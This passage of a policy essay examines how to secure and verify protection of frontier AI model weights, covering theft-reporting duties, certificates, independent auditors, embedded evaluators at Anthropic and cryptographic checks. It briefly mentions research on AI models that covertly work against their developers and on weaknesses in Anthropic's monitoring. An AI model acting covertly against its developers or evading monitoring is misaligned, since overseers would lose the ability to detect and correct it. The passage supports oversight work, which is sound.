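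Anthropic's June proposal would go further than California's law by covering contractors, but it doesn't include a reward.

### A reporting duty that developers would have reason to obey

The evidence favours a duty to report any theft of weights, or any unauthorised access to the systems that hold them, even if no one has been hurt. Requiring an injury makes sense for car crashes, where the harm is immediate, but stolen weights may cause harm years later and in another country, too late for a warning to be of much use to other developers.

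The first report should be quick, short and confidential. Three to five days is enough time for a developer to report that something has happened, and it can send details later. The report should be confidential partly because details of an unfixed flaw would help other thieves. The stronger reason, from Laube and Böhme's model, is that developers have a reason not to look for breaches if reporting them harms the developer. For the same reason, a developer that reports a theft promptly shouldn't be fined for it.

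The law also has to discourage developers from staying ignorant of thefts. It could require them to keep logs long enough to investigate a slow intruder, and to test regularly whether their staff would notice a theft. An auditor still couldn't tell whether a developer had hidden a theft or missed it, but could easily tell whether it had deleted its logs after 90 days. Developers would then be held responsible for failing to look for thefts rather than for failing to find them, which is partly outside their control.

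To deter concealment, penalties would have to be much larger than current American ones. If reporting costs a developer $10 million and it thinks a hidden theft has a 10% chance of coming out (both invented figures), a fine deters concealment only if it exceeds $100 million. California's $1 million fine would add an expected cost of $100,000. A fine of 3% of revenue, as in Europe, would be $1.5 billion for a developer with $50 billion in revenue, which is easily enough. Anthropic also proposes penalties that scale with revenue. Even very large penalties are limited by what a company can pay. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its filing that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

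Confidential reports help authorities and other developers, but they have the serious drawback of leaving *d* unchanged, because customers and investors can't react to thefts they never hear about. Listed companies would still have to announce material thefts under the SEC's rule, which is a good reason to keep it. The authority could name other developers after a fixed delay, perhaps a year, once they had fixed the vulnerability. A delay would weaken the incentive to avoid looking for thefts without removing it, and nobody knows by how much, because no country has tried this with model weights.

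In the meantime, the authority could publish totals. California is due to start publishing anonymous yearly summaries of its incident reports in 2027. Under the current definition, a summary could show no incidents even if every developer in the state had had its weights stolen. If silent thefts counted, a summary with no incidents would at least mean that no developer had reported knowing of one, even though hiding a theft could cost far more than admitting it.

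## Whether audits, certificates and technical proofs can tell strong security from weak

Reporting duties apply once something has gone wrong. An investor or regulator who wants to know beforehand how well a developer protects its model weights needs assurance, which is evidence from an independent party that a claim about security is true. Assurance usually comes as a certificate, such as the SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates that Anthropic listed in 2025.

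### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 examine

SOC 2 is a report that an accounting firm writes about a company's controls. The company describes the system it wants examined and lists the controls it operates there. For a Type 2 report, the version Anthropic holds, the auditor checks samples of records from a period of several months to see whether staff followed those controls. If the company says that managers review access rights every quarter, the auditor asks to see the reviews. The auditor's job does not include judging whether a quarterly review would hinder a foreign intelligence service.

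ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing security. A company that wants the certificate has to identify its risks, decide what to do about each one, and explain which of 93 reference controls it uses. Auditors check every year that it follows this process. The standard lets managers accept a risk instead of reducing it, so a company could record that it can't stop a state attacker, have an executive formally accept that risk, and still pass.

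Both certificates rule out some carelessness, and a company that couldn't get them would probably be easy to steal from. But a state can steal the weights without any of the listed controls failing. It might use a software flaw that nobody else knows about, or pay an employee with authorized access. In either case, the samples the auditor checks would look normal.

Customers also tend to want an audit of the service that handles their data, not of the systems that hold the model weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a company can protect its public service well but leave the places where it stores model weights comparatively exposed.

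### What a pass is worth

How much an outsider learns from a certificate depends mainly on how many weak developers also get one. Suppose 10 out of 100 developers have strong security, and all 10 are certified. If 80% of the 90 weak developers are certified too, that adds 72, and an outsider should be only 12% confident that a certified developer is strong. If only 10% of the weak developers are certified, that adds nine, and the outsider's confidence rises to 53%.

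| Share of weak developers that pass (illustrative) | Confidence that a developer is strong after it passes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 1% | 92% |

Collecting several easy certificates does little to show that a developer's security is strong. If a developer passes two separate tests, each of which 80% of weak developers pass, confidence that its security is strong rises only to 15%, or less if the same weak developers tend to pass both.

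In the earlier invented example, a certificate that only strong developers could get made strong security worth its cost. Strong security would still be worth its cost if 10% of weak developers got the certificate, because a strong developer could expect $270 million more business than a weak one, which exceeds the $50 million shortfall. If 80% of weak developers got it, the difference would be $60 million if customers paid as much for the easier certificate, but they would have little reason to.

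### Website seals that attracted the wrong websites

A certificate can even be a bad sign. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, studied about half a million popular websites, some of which displayed seals meant to reassure visitors. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads to check for spyware. Of the sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one.

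By Edelman's counts, untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to hold the seal. In the table's terms, weak applicants passed more often than strong ones, so seeing the seal should have lowered a visitor's confidence in a site. TRUSTe relied largely on what sites said about themselves, and the sites paid its fees. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and it had concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

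TRUSTe's seal apparently became a less reliable sign of trustworthiness over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, while 3.4% of its members in January 2006 were. Edelman's comparison assumes that sites hadn't changed their behaviour in between. His explanation is that the first members were reputable companies, and that less reputable ones could then benefit from the reputation those members had given the seal.

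TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change something first. But a test that 88% of applicants pass can still let most of the bad ones through. Stronger objections are that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and that SiteAdvisor marked sites down for heavy emailing, which TRUSTe's rules allowed. Visitors probably didn't know what the rules allowed, though, and took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. A customer who takes SOC 2 as a sign that a developer's weights are safe makes the same mistake.

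A competing seal, BBBOnLine Privacy, examined its applicants more thoroughly, and only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. These numbers are too small to be sure the seal was better, and its advantage disappeared when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. The program later closed to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

Nobody has done a similar study of AI companies. There are so few frontier developers that they may all end up with the same certificates, which would then be uninformative rather than misleading.

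### Who pays the evaluator

Governments have tried both paying for security evaluations themselves and having vendors pay. Anderson and Moore describe the Orange Book, a scheme under which US National Security Agency staff evaluated products at public expense from the 1980s. The evaluators were cautious and slow, and products were often too outdated to use by the time they passed. Government managers who wanted newer software bought products whose vendors had only applied for evaluation.

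NATO governments then set up a successor, the Common Criteria, in which vendors mostly pay commercial laboratories to evaluate their products. They shop around for the most lenient laboratory. The national agencies that license the laboratories are reluctant to revoke a licence, even after a scandal, because doing so would damage confidence in the whole scheme.

The best evidence that this problem is fixable comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The most polluting plants there had to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and sent their readings to the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, and a firm couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements, because plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below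 the cost of taking them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half for a new system, which changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
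- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit and a small profit.
- Independent engineers returned unannounced to measure a random fifth of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard, and many of these were just below the limit. The new system cut these false readings by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement wasn't simply due to more honest firms signing up. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made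 most of the reductions.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, although Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped separately. They argue that the changes support each other. For example, a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody rechecked the readings.

Frontier developers could pay into a similar fund, with an outside body assigning auditors at random and a second team rechecking a fifth of the findings. This should work for facts that two teams can establish separately, such as how many accounts can read the weights or how long the company keeps its logs. It wouldn't work for the chance that a leading state could break into the developer's systems, because neither team can measure that. Random assignment would also do less to break up close relationships in an industry with a handful of developers and few qualified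 auditors. The plants cleaned up because a regulator was ready to punish them, so even an accurate audit might not improve a developer's security if nobody acted on it.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how far outsiders can rely on an audit. A high level doesn't imply strong security, because an auditor could be extremely confident that a developer's security is terrible.

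| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can see | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system from the outside, some documents and key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Internal records, past incidents, staff in many departments | Problems in places the auditors didn't sample; long-running concealment |
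| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, decision or relevant employee, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus short-notice inspections and tests of the hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain, but an AAL-2 audit would cost about a thousandth as much as a $1 billion training run, so money shouldn't be the main obstacle for a frontier developer. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be by the middle of the year. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with significant investment.

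Sampling is a serious weakness of AAL-2 for weight theft, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights. If a developer keeps copies in 40 places and guards one of them badly, auditors who inspect ten places at random have a one in four chance of visiting the badly guarded one.

The developer may pay for an AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit, though at AAL-2 the auditor should have other sources of income. From AAL-3 upwards, someone else has to pay. The Gujarat trial suggests that independent payment is needed at the lower levels too. An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on the company's word, so outsiders would find it hard to tell a lenient auditor from a careful one. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

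The public would get a summary or a redacted audit report in a standard format, while the board, the executives and sometimes a regulator would get the full one. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would assume the worst, which would restore some of the pressure to disclose that secrecy removes. Findings would also lapse when the facts behind them changed. This partly addresses the problem that a single audit can't show whether security stays strong afterwards, but someone would still have to notice the change.

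Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies or insure AI risks, and those organisations stand to gain if audits become normal.

### RAND's four ways to enforce security standards

An auditor also needs a standard to check against and someone to insist on the audit. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examines seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sets out four models for governing AI security. The table's entries on who would pay are inferences from how similar schemes work.

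| Model | Who gets access | Likely payer | What the public learns | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Government inspectors and hired hackers | Taxpayers for the tests, developers for the improvements | Which developers break the rules | The test results and the details of any weakness |
| Authorisation for federal use | An outside assessor and a government office | The developer | Which developers have authorisation | Weak spots in systems the government doesn't use |
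| Industry certification | An outside assessor and an industry committee | The developer | A register of certified companies, and failures to comply | Weaknesses that the industry's own standard ignores |
| Self-regulation with government help | Whoever the developer invites | The developer, and taxpayers for government tests | Whatever the developer chooses | Everything else |

Mitch and colleagues expect government-enforced standards to produce the best security and impose the heaviest burden. Of their three compliance regimes, only this one includes independent government penetration testing, in which government hackers try to break in, and an explicit aim of stopping state attackers. Developers can opt out of all the other models. A developer could give up federal contracts if their requirements became too strict, and an industry scheme may need lenient requirements to attract members,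 much as TRUSTe did. These rankings are informed judgements, because nobody has tried any of the models on AI developers.

A clean audit can be almost no evidence of strong security if the standard is weak. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 for the whole industry once models can automate AI research, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic could therefore pass an audit of every commitment in the policy with security well below SL4.

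### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic began letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) added the non-profit METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR sent six people and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

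Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations. As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also admitted that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) answers with a flat "No". METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges also considers METR understaffed and objects that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The last objection is the most serious, because an evaluator who could lose access has a reason to be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did. METR could embarrass Anthropic by announcing that the company had ended its access,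 but a gradual loss of cooperation would be harder to prove.

Government evaluators could have stronger protection. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. A similar law for AI could let evaluators demand access and could fund them through a public budget or a levy on the industry. Evaluators with security clearances could also compare what they saw with intelligence about foreign break-ins. Investors might still learn little, since bank supervisors keep most of their findings about individual banks confidential. Government evaluators could also be as slow as those who ran the Orange Book.

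Embedded evaluators increase the number of people a state could bribe, but those assessing security could do much of their work without read access to the weights.

Embedded evaluators have so far provided little evidence about weight theft because they have mostly studied other things. Accenture's work includes testing models, their safeguards and their alignment, meaning whether the models pursue the goals their developers intended. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise deals with AI models that covertly work against their developers. But its proposed method, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific claims, would suit security well. For example, evaluators could look for exceptions to a claim that every access to the weights needs a second person's approval. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if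 evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR had already reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under older, more restrictive terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback.

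METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low. Its main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and it put less weight on the company's safeguards. This was the same review in which examples withheld from the public made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

The review concerned misalignment rather than theft, and Anthropic may watch for human intruders more carefully than it watches its models. Still, this is a rare case where outsiders can compare the public's impression with that of a better-informed reader, who came away with a worse one. One case can't show that this usually happens, but Anthropic chose what to withhold, so outsiders shouldn't assume that the hidden evidence resembles what they can see.

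Giving outside assessors more access doesn't guarantee that the public will see more. METR had a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say when they depended on redacted evidence.

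A security audit would probably need redactions at least as heavy, because the evidence could help thieves as well as competitors. Readers would then have to trust the auditor instead of the developer, and they can't easily judge the auditor's work either. That makes it more important that the auditor is paid independently and that someone rechecks the work. The December 2026 security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic were instead limited by what the reviewer could see, at least by Anthropic's account, because RAND had no access to the company's internal systems.

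### Checking a claim without seeing the secrets

Technical methods could reduce how much outsiders have to take on trust. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the difficulty as a privacy problem, which arises when an evaluator needs facts that a developer wants to keep private. The problem is mutual if the evaluator also has secrets that the developer needs or wants.

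In a security test, the evaluator might need to know what sets off an alarm, and the developer would like to know when and how the testers will attack. A developer that learns the timing can put its best staff on duty that week. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the evaluator's secrets get too little attention in existing methods.

One technique lets auditors detect whether a company has rewritten its records. Each night the developer runs its access log through a mathematical function that produces a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. A thief can't learn anything useful from it. An auditor who later receives the log can recompute the fingerprint, which will differ if even one entry has changed. But a match doesn't show that the log was complete or accurate when the fingerprint was made.

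Remote attestation lets an outsider check what software a computer is running without visiting the data centre. A chip in the computer holds a secret key from its manufacturer. When the software starts, the chip takes the software's fingerprint and signs it with the key. The outsider can confirm that the signature is genuine and that the fingerprint matches a version auditors have approved, perhaps one with no command for exporting weights. Attestation can't show that the approved software has no flaws, and someone with physical access to the machine might extract the key from the chip.

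A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about data it keeps hidden. It could prove, for example, that every entry in the fingerprinted log has approvals from two different accounts, without revealing whose accounts they are. The proof would still be valid if one employee controlled both accounts.

Technical proofs would let anyone check a claim, whereas an audit depends on a few people with access. Developers and chip companies would probably pay for most of the engineering, and Brundage and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to help fund the research. The technology is at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried evaluations inside secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that customers don't use.

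Technical proofs are also better suited to ruling out a hidden training run than a forgotten copy of a model's weights. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to account for a company's computing power so that it can't hide a major training run, which needs thousands of chips that are hard to conceal. A copy of the weights can fit on a single hard drive, and a proof about the known copies doesn't show that there are no others.

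### Can any test stand in for a state attacker?

A team hired to steal a dummy file will have far less money and time than a state, and it can't lawfully blackmail an engineer or threaten a technician's family.

Testers can partly make up for this by starting with the access a state would pay for. The developer could give them an engineer's password, a technician's badge, or control of one machine, as if they had used an unknown flaw to get in. They would then try to reach the file and copy it out unnoticed. This skips the stage at which a state's money and ruthlessness probably help most, and tests the defences that remain. It still falls short of a real state attack, because a state can also spend more on the later stages and wait months for a mistake, whereas testers have a deadline.

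The testers' ability also needs testing. Auditors could build replicas of the developer's system and secretly weaken each one, for instance by removing the limit on outgoing data. If the team failed to steal the file from one of ten weakened replicas, that would suggest about 10% of weak developers would pass. By the earlier calculation, a pass on the real system would then raise an outsider's confidence from 10% to 53%. With only ten replicas, the estimate would be rough, and it would cover only the kinds of weakness the auditors had thought to create.

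Repeating the test helps up to a point. If a team fails in all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 17%, and a state attacker's rate would presumably be higher.

A domestic intelligence service is probably the closest stand-in for a foreign one in a security test. Its hackers may know of flaws that no private tester knows about, and they study how other states operate. Mitch and colleagues include government penetration testing in their strictest model, and suggest giving developers more access to it under the voluntary one. But an agency might not want to use its best methods in a test, since the developer could learn to detect them. The public would also have to accept the agency's verdict without seeing much of the evidence, and a developer's foreign customers might not trust it.

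As Herley's argument implies, all these tests are better at exposing weak developers than at confirming strong ones. If a well-funded team repeatedly tried and failed to steal a developer's dummy file, the developer could make a good case that it had reached SL3. If government hackers also failed after starting with a stolen password, that would be some evidence for SL4. Nobody is likely to stage a $1 billion test attack, so a regulator who demanded proof of SL5 would have to rely on an argument about how the defences work.
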